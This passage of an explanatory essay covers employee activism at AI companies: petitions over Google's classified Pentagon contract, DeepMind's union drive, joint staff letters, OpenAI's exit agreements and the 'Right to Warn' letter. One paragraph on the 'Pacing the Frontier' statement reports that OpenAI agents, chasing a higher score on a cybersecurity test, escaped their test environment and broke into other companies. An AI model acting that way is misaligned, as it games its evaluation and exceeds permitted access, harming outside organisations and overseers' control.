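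The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. It also says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had reviewed OpenAI's wording, told Nolan that Google lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI had obtained. He also thought Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so the unpublished parts might weaken its guarantees.

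Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied to staff the next day. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote in an internal memo quoted in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Walker said that Google agreed with the consensus against using current AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He did not directly confirm that the contract existed or explain how Google would check compliance on a network it cannot see.

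Google was more open with the press. The company said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, in a statement carried by Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The statement is a reasonable defence against the charge that Google had acted unusually, but it doesn't address the signers' point about monitoring. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that the main response to staff concerns had been to encourage trust in the leadership.

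The list kept growing after the deal. By 4 May it had about 1,000 names, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher. Google kept the contract, and Liguori resigned in October.

### Why the outcomes differed

A much larger share of employees signed the 2018 petition than the 2026 one. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so 4,000 signatures came to nearly 5% of them. It had about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so 600 signatures came to only 0.3%, and even 1,000 would be about 0.5%. These shares are a poor measure of how many people agreed with each letter, especially since many employees in 2026 had not heard of the contract or the petition.

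Weaker internal forums probably explain some of the gap. The 2018 protest grew out of a mailing list, and Google later closed many such lists along with its internal social network. Staff who can't see one another's reactions find it harder to learn that they agree. The fifth row of the table describes this problem.

Earlier firings, especially Google's dismissal of employees after the 2024 Project Nimbus sit-ins, may also have raised employees' thresholds for signing. The many requests for anonymity are consistent with this. But signing a letter is different from joining a sit-in, and without a comparable figure for 2018 it is impossible to say whether signers had become more afraid.

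Forums and firings might explain a shorter list, but not why management was less willing to listen. One possible reason is money. The Next Web puts Maven's value at a few million dollars and the market for classified AI in the tens of billions. But in leaked emails that The Intercept reported on in 2018, Google staff predicted that the Maven work might eventually bring in $250 million a year.

A few months after the Maven decision, Google also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Google may have had little chance of winning, so it may have given up less than the $10 billion suggests. Still, the withdrawal shows that a large contract did not automatically outweigh staff objections in 2018.

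The labour market changed as well. Google was hiring quickly in 2018, but in January 2023 it announced about 12,000 job cuts. Layoffs may well have weakened the position of ordinary software engineers, as Laura Nolan argued, but AI researchers remained scarce. Many DeepMind researchers signed in 2026, but even they did not get a different contract.

Google had a stronger political reason to reject the petitioners' demand in 2026 than in 2018, when it could leave Maven without obvious punishment. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted terms for lawful use. If Google turned the Pentagon down, it could expect to put its other government business at risk and probably lose the work to a competitor.

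Political pressure in 2026 cannot explain the whole change, though, because Google had started rebuilding its military business years before. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and management had probably already changed its mind by the time it dropped the pledges in February 2025. The petitioners in 2026 were opposing an established strategy, rather than questioning one contract at a company unsure about defence work, as petitioners had in 2018.

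The timing also weakened the 2026 letter, which employees delivered on the day of signing. Maven was already running when Google had to decide whether to renew it, so employees had several months to organise, resign and embarrass the company. A petition against an existing contract may have a better chance as the renewal date approaches, if staff know the date.

With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can measure how much each explanation contributed. The change in strategy and the political damage from refusing seem the most important, because they bear directly on management's decision and both were clear before anyone counted signatures. Closed forums and fear probably made the petition smaller, but another 3,400 names seem unlikely to have changed the result in one afternoon.

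### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London want a more permanent form of influence. They began organising after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. By early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would give the union a formal role in bargaining for staff. The company pointed out that its employees as a whole had not voted on unionising. The union did not say how many members took part, so the result does not show how much support it has among the roughly 1,000 staff it hopes to represent.

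The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Even if management kept a contract, that right would help employees who object to it.

The union and its partner, Unite, gave Google ten working days to recognise them voluntarily. Google declined in a letter of 19 May but agreed to hold talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes Google describing the request as one to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a list that did not include military contracts.

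The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, quotes union officer John Chadfield as saying management treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question.

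By 1 December staff were expecting a ballot, but no date had been reported. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the drive, reports that the organisers hope more than half of about 1,200 eligible employees will vote. A majority of the votes cast would be enough to win.

A ballot avoids much of the problem Granovetter described, because employees vote in secret and do not need to see hundreds of colleagues go first. If the unions win, Google must by law bargain with them, whereas it can ignore a petition. Organisers still need people to join and campaign openly enough to reach a ballot, and recent changes in British law may help. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after unions gained a right of access to workplaces.

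Winning union recognition might still not give staff a say over military work. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers want to limit bargaining to subjects such as holiday pay and hours. British law largely supports their position, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The unions would have to persuade Google to discuss ethics, or pressure it into doing so by other means.

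Employees may have some leverage. Organisers have talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving core products such as Gemini. Steinhorn's sources say that the company worries about losing researchers and has not laid any off at DeepMind for years. Replacing a whole team would also be slow and expensive. But striking would be much riskier for each employee than signing a petition, and Liguori, who supports the union, told Steinhorn that staff were not close to a strike.

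### Meta's petition over staff data

In a 2026 petition to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other leaders, employees demanded that the company not collect their "computer-use" data, such as keystrokes, for training AI models. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, posted online by the user zeroonetwothree, reproduces the text.

The petitioners wrote that management had first announced the programme in an internal group with a limited audience. When employees asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, they were not given any completed reviews, although the petitioners said company rules required one before anyone processed staff data. This gave the petitioners a procedural complaint that even colleagues who liked the programme could support.

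Meta had a practical reason for collecting the data. According to News Times, a spokesperson said that to build agents that help people with everyday tasks on computers, the company's models needed "real examples of how people actually use them". Recordings of actual work may well be better than artificial exercises. Meta could also have recruited paid volunteers, although they might work differently from ordinary staff.

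In May organisers put flyers in meeting rooms and toilets and on vending machines, reaching employees who had not seen the internal discussion. CXM's *The AI Backlash Arrives* reported that the petition had passed 1,000 signatures, a little over 1% of Meta's workforce. Meta was about to start notifying the 10% of employees it was laying off. The layoffs may have made some people more willing to sign, because they had little to lose, and others more cautious.

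CXM mentioned no concession from Meta, which answered questions about the flyers by repeating its defence of the software. Some Meta employees in Britain, who had apparently also concluded that a petition might not be enough, started a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers, the same union branch that organises at DeepMind.

### How typical these cases are

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) compared petitions like these with other campaigns in a survey of six years of activism by AI researchers and technology workers. He attributed the activists' successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power from the high demand for scarce talent. He was uncertain whether either advantage would last.

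The classified contract is a useful test of Belfield's account. Demand for leading researchers was even higher in 2026, so scarcity alone was evidently not enough. The researchers' culture may have become less coherent as AI companies grew and more staff came to see military work as legitimate, but this is only a guess without comparable surveys from both years.

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan drew on public records of a decade of collective action and identified three grounds on which workers claim a say over AI: being subject to a system, controlling what their labour produces, and knowing the technology closely. Meta's petitioners relied mainly on the first ground, since the software recorded them.

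Google's signers based their petition on two claims: that they did not want their work to contribute to killing or surveillance, and that they knew how AI systems make mistakes. The second claim is weaker for classified work, because few of them would see how the military used Gemini after delivery. This partly explains why they wanted Google to refuse the contract altogether, while OpenAI's staff mostly debated contract terms.

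Some lesser-known petitions were less successful than the one against Project Maven. In February 2019, Microsoft employees opposed a contract worth up to $479 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms, and Microsoft kept the contract. In 2020, Google employees asked Pichai to stop selling technology to the police. Fortune (2020) reported that Google refused and said its generally available products would remain available to governments and police departments.

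Google staff had more success opposing Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter in August 2018 asking for more transparency, and the following July a Google executive told the US Senate that the company had ended the project. Politicians from both parties had also criticized Dragonfly, whereas in 2026 the US government wanted Google's contract to go ahead. Staff pressure may work best when it adds to pressure from powerful outsiders.

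Anyone judging petitions by the best-known cases will probably overestimate how often they succeed. Suppose that 10 out of 100 petitions worked, and that journalists covered eight of those successes but only 12 of the 90 failures. Readers would know of 20 petitions, eight of them successful, and might think the success rate was 40% when it was 10%. These numbers are invented, but Maven is famous in large part because Google retreated.

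Secrecy can also hide successes. A manager who quietly drops a project after ten engineers complain has no reason to tell a journalist, and the engineers may see no need to either. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's records would miss a case like this because nobody made it public. The famous cases are therefore a better guide to what happens once a dispute becomes public than to how often employees get their way.

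## Joint letters by staff of rival companies

Management can answer a petition by arguing that a rival will take the work if the company refuses it. Project Maven offers some support for this argument, because Palantir took over work that Google gave up, and Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft did too. Staff of competing companies try to counter the argument with a joint letter asking all their employers to refuse together.

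### When refusing together can work

Suppose a government asks two AI companies to drop their limits on how it may use their models. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the companies.

| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 3: the government buys on the companies' terms | 0: the rival gets the contract |
| Company accepts | 2: the company gets the contract but upsets its staff | 1: both share the work on the government's terms |

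This company does best by copying its rival. If it thinks the rival will refuse with probability q, refusing is worth 3q and accepting is worth 2q + (1 − q), which equals 1 + q. It should therefore refuse if q is more than one half. A joint letter can help by convincing executives that the rival will probably refuse.

That would not be enough if accepting alone were worth 4, perhaps because the contract was very large. The company would then gain by accepting whatever its rival did, which is called a prisoner's dilemma. Learning that the rival planned to refuse would only make accepting more tempting. Staff would have to change the payoffs. If enough researchers were ready to resign over the contract to lower the company's payoff from accepting by 2, accepting would be worth 2 if the rival refused and −1 if it accepted, and refusing would be better in both cases. But signing a letter does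 not commit anyone to resigning.

The plan can also fail if a third supplier that never joined it accepts the government's terms and has a good enough product, because two refusals then no longer win better terms. If the value of two refusals falls from 3 to 1, both companies in the original table would do better to accept. Even a letter with thousands of signatures shows executives only what the rival's staff want, while the rival's executives make the decision.

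### "We Will Not Be Divided"

This letter appeared in the last week of February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands. It argued that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The first table is based on the same reasoning, that better information about a rival can change a company's choice.

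The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, all the signers were verified current employees, and about half had published their names. The others had to trust the organisers with their identities so that their employment could be confirmed, and readers had to rely on the organisers' checks for those unnamed signers.

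Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the afternoon of Thursday 26 February. Engadget soon found over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total reached nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost a thousand. A total of 900 signers was less than half a per cent of the two companies' combined workforce, though most of those employees do not work on AI models.

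For about a day, the letter's signatories seemed to be getting what they wanted. On the Friday, Altman said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He told CNBC that he didn't "personally think the Pentagon should be threatening DPA against these companies". The DPA, or Defense Production Act, lets the government compel firms to prioritise its orders. That night he announced OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement. Google signed its classified contract in April, and one outside researcher considered its guarantee on surveillance weaker than OpenAI's.

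The letter urged Google and OpenAI to refuse outright, but neither did. OpenAI could argue that its contract protected the same limits, and it tightened the wording on surveillance within days, though staff were only one of several groups complaining. Google seems to have done less than OpenAI.

The letter had two weaknesses from the start. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon for classified work earlier that week, so the military would still have had a supplier if Google and OpenAI had refused. The government was also threatening to punish Anthropic, so a company that refused risked more than losing one contract. The letter was written to reassure each company about the other, but that reassurance was of little use by the time Google decided in April.

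### The employees' court brief

On 9 March, Anthropic sued over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which lets people outside a lawsuit give the court their views. The group included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* had noted in February that Dean supported Anthropic's position.

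The signers acted in a personal capacity and asked nothing of their own employers. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". This gave them a reason to help Anthropic, a competitor, even if they disagreed with its views on weapons. An employee who thought Anthropic's limits were too strict could still worry that the government might treat the next supplier the same way.

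A brief also avoids some of the problems of a joint letter. A judge can rule against the government whether or not xAI joins, and 30 well-qualified names may be as useful to a court as 900. Anthropic's side won in August, when Judge Lin found that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation, though this does not show that the brief influenced her.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months after the Pentagon letter, staff tried a different solution to the same problem with the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signers feared that this could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

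The statement says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A government can also bind a company that would not sign a voluntary agreement.

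Staff of rival companies also have a legal reason to appeal to government. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, warned that coordinating a slowdown raised antitrust issues. US law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, but generally lets them lobby the government together.

Two events in the preceding weeks help explain the statement. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The statement never mentions the breach, and its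 argument about automated research is closer to Anthropic's, but the breach probably explains more about why so many people signed that week.

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Willison. For comparison, The Hill counted 13 signers of the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early breakdown by Andrew Trask, who took his staff numbers from LinkedIn.

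| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers, evening of 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The Google figure is the least reliable, because some signers may work outside DeepMind. Meta had 62 signers in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved. thezvi noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so signing took less courage there than it would at a company whose leaders disagreed. Anthropic's high share therefore does not necessarily mean that its staff were more worried.

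Signers also had different reasons for signing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

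The mild wording made this coalition possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He pointed out that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by describing how it could improve commutes. Thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures. Both may be right, since a vague request is easier to sign but also lets officials agree with it and do very little.

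### How companies and officials responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Meta's position was especially awkward. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports this split and the main outside objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Other critics suspected established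 companies of wanting rules to keep out new competitors, though nobody has shown that this was their motive.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is partly fair when applied to chief executives and chief scientists, who have much more control than an ordinary engineer. OpenAI's pause in training after the breach shows that a company can stop some work on its own. But a short pause after an accident harms a company far less than falling permanently behind, which, according to the statement, is what companies fear.

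The first reaction in Washington was fairly encouraging. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that President Trump had suggested further controls on AI development, and Congressman Ted Lieu linked the statement to his proposed "kill-switch" bill. By September, Trump was opposed. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

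Trump was responding more to the chief executives than to their staff, but his reasons applied equally to the July request. He saw AI as a contest with China and thought regulation might cause the United States to lose. Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) also described Congress as divided and inactive, and judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Staff had failed to persuade executives in February, but by September many executives agreed with them and the government had become the main obstacle.

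### Whether researchers now shape company policy

Curi argues that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in shaping the debate over AI safety and regulation. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to retain top researchers, which is a plausible explanation. Her strongest examples concern OpenAI's politics.

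The best-documented case is Greg Brockman's cancelled donation. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on US elections). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that it had been "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

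Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with Brockman's decision. Brockman's explanation fits this fairly well, since an argument that distracts a whole company is one of the few problems that staff can cause for its president. But he also faced intense outside criticism, and the midterm elections were only about five weeks away. The decision shows that staff could make an executive's political spending uncomfortable, but because the money was his own, it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI itself lobbies.

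OpenAI's support for state legislation is more directly related to company policy. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. Employees say they deserve part of the credit for this support, but a spokesperson told Curi that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

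The company's explanation is believable, given that its agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. It also overlaps with the researchers' account, because the researchers test the models and tell executives what the results mean. They may have changed the company's position by presenting evidence, without threatening to leave or embarrassing anyone. Dated internal messages might show whether executives changed their position after a test result or after a staff revolt, but no such messages about the bills are public.

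Ordinary lobbying could also explain the late support in California. Curi's sources close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to make it as favourable to them as possible. A company with that aim might endorse a bill even if none of its researchers cared about it.

One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led in driving policy. In one respect this is better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own claims, because the source clearly disliked that influence and had no wish to flatter them. But it comes from a single anonymous outsider, and OpenAI's representatives may have found it convenient to blame the company's scientists when the company disappointed officials. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing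 to an accord it had recently signed with the president.

Researchers at both OpenAI and Google failed to get their way on the Pentagon contracts, which anyone claiming broad influence also has to explain. The difference may be how much executives stood to lose by giving in. Brockman could save $25 million by giving in, and OpenAI could support bills in two states without losing a major customer. Refusing the Pentagon would have meant giving up the work and risking the treatment that Anthropic received.

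## Confidentiality agreements and equity

Researchers who warn the public about AI often leave out their evidence because they promised, when they took the job, to keep company information secret. Some also promised when they left that they would never criticise their former employer. People take such promises very seriously when the company controls shares that make up most of their wealth.

### What each term can forbid

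| Term | What it restricts | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Sharing non-public information learned at work | Does not cover what the person learned elsewhere, and cannot lawfully block reports that whistleblower statutes protect |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even truthfully and from public information | The person generally has to get something new in return, such as severance pay, and protected reports are again exempt |
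| Clause on vested equity | Keeping shares already earned, unless the person signs a further agreement and obeys it | Unusual, and of doubtful enforceability |
| Control over share sales | Selling shares without the company's permission | Normal and generally lawful at private companies, but using it to punish a protected report could be retaliation |

Suppose a researcher thinks a company releases its models carelessly. A confidentiality agreement stops them from publishing internal test results, but they can still use public information to criticize the company. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits that criticism too. A company may therefore have good reasons to protect its secrets but much weaker reasons to ban criticism.

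### OpenAI's exit documents

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to Piper's report, as quoted by Futurism.

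According to documents that Vox later published, OpenAI told departing staff in a termination letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, the company's form of equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, an OpenAI representative insisted on the deadline.

Another former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent documents with a different threat. Anyone who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. They would still own their equity but might be unable to sell it for years. OpenAI could therefore put heavy pressure on someone and still truthfully say that it had never taken back vested equity.

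Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he "gambled the money", which is fair, since he could not have known that OpenAI would back down. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but he still had to keep its information confidential.

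The number of people who did sign is uncertain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after the revelations, estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed. That figure came from a list of former employees, several of whom replied that they had never signed such an agreement.

The agreement, as quoted in the same post, barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and made signers liable for damages if they broke it. One signer had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed, and later learned from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But a person with seven days to decide and most of their savings at stake may not want to test that in court.

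### What executives said they knew

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have, as quoted by Gizmodo. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

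The leaked documents make these accounts harder to accept. A termination letter with Kwon's signature plainly stated the 60-day condition. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers for the entity that handled employees' equity. Several passages in those papers gave the company wide power to cancel vested units or block their sale.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the documents, but chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading them closely, so he may have been telling the truth about what he knew. Kwon is less likely to have been unaware of the condition, because it appeared in a letter written for departing employees, though he too may have signed a standard form without thinking about it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

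### The reversal and the complaint to the SEC

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees.

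OpenAI's messages about the release were inconsistent. Some people received an email stating that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement, while others heard only that it was releasing them from particular clauses. One recipient wondered whether an email could change a contract that required both parties to sign any amendment. Another, who had left before the equity clause existed, wanted to announce the release but noticed that the agreement still barred signatories from mentioning it. OpenAI gave permission when asked.

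This kind of secrecy also misleads outsiders. If former employees cannot reveal that they have promised not to criticise a company, the public may take their silence as approval.

The dispute then moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce those rules against OpenAI in a letter of 1 July 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that they referred to a formal complaint already filed and wanted the SEC to review OpenAI's recent corrections as well as its earlier agreements.

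Besides non-disparagement, this complaint concerned limits on disclosure. Transformer notes that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before making some disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. The clause's wording gave employees reason to think the company could stop a report, but those records would show whether it ever did.

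It is unclear what the SEC did with the complaint, partly because the agency generally keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case. The Information reports that OpenAI has removed the exit policy. Press coverage and staff anger seem to have brought about most of this change, since OpenAI reversed itself more than a month before the letter to the SEC.

### Severance terms at other companies

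Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, though on milder terms. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in mid-2022 after six months, signed one in return for a cash payment. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The agreement was mutual and secret. It let him report crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities and make disclosures protected by British employment law, but he could not have told a journalist that he thought the company was making a lawful mistake.

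After Anthropic released him from the agreement in 2024, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between developers. The agreement had therefore kept a mostly favourable opinion from the public. He also thought he had undervalued his "ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered refusing the money.

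In mid-2024, Anthropic said it had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them on 1 June. The company first described some older agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Former staff replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it, and Anthropic then confirmed that everyone was now free to say they had signed. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that any future non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing the clause.

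Severance agreements often contain these terms for ordinary reasons. A company that has dismissed someone may be unable to answer their public complaints without revealing private information about them or their colleagues. The employee gives up a right to criticise in exchange for money the company did not otherwise owe. Someone who refuses loses perhaps a few months' pay, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing several years' earnings.

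Even so, in March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her critical memoir under a non-disparagement term in her 2017 severance agreement. Meta called the book false and defamatory. Her case was not mainly about AI, but it shows that a large technology company will sometimes enforce such a term years later.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

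On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other two were Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had previously worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

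The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
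4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signers limited it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signers said so little, but readers could not tell whether this was the reason or whether the signers had little more to reveal.

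The table compares the four principles with what companies had publicly promised by late 2026.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on criticism about risks | Mostly adopted in 2024, except for mutual agreements | Mostly adopted in 2024 | No clear public promise |
| 2. Anonymous process | Partly: an anonymous line to the compliance team | Partly: anonymous reports about its safety policy, with regular updates to the board | Internal channels; Meta was developing an anonymous route for AI risks |
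| 3. Open criticism | Partly: protects good-faith disagreement but treats media leaks as misconduct | Partly: says its contracts will not block safety concerns | No clear public promise |
| 4. Protection for disclosure as a last resort | Only where the law requires it | No clear public promise | No clear public promise |

Companies have made the most progress on the first principle, which is easy for them to adopt because a business can keep its secrets without forbidding criticism. OpenAI also published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, a decision AIWI links to the revelations about the company's exit agreements. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set up the independent organisation proposed in the second principle. xAI says staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats, which also falls well short of that principle.

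Management has a serious objection to the fourth principle. The principle would leave employees to judge when other processes had failed, and an employee who judged wrongly could publish information that no one could make secret again. The signers answered that companies could largely avoid this by building a process that employees trusted.

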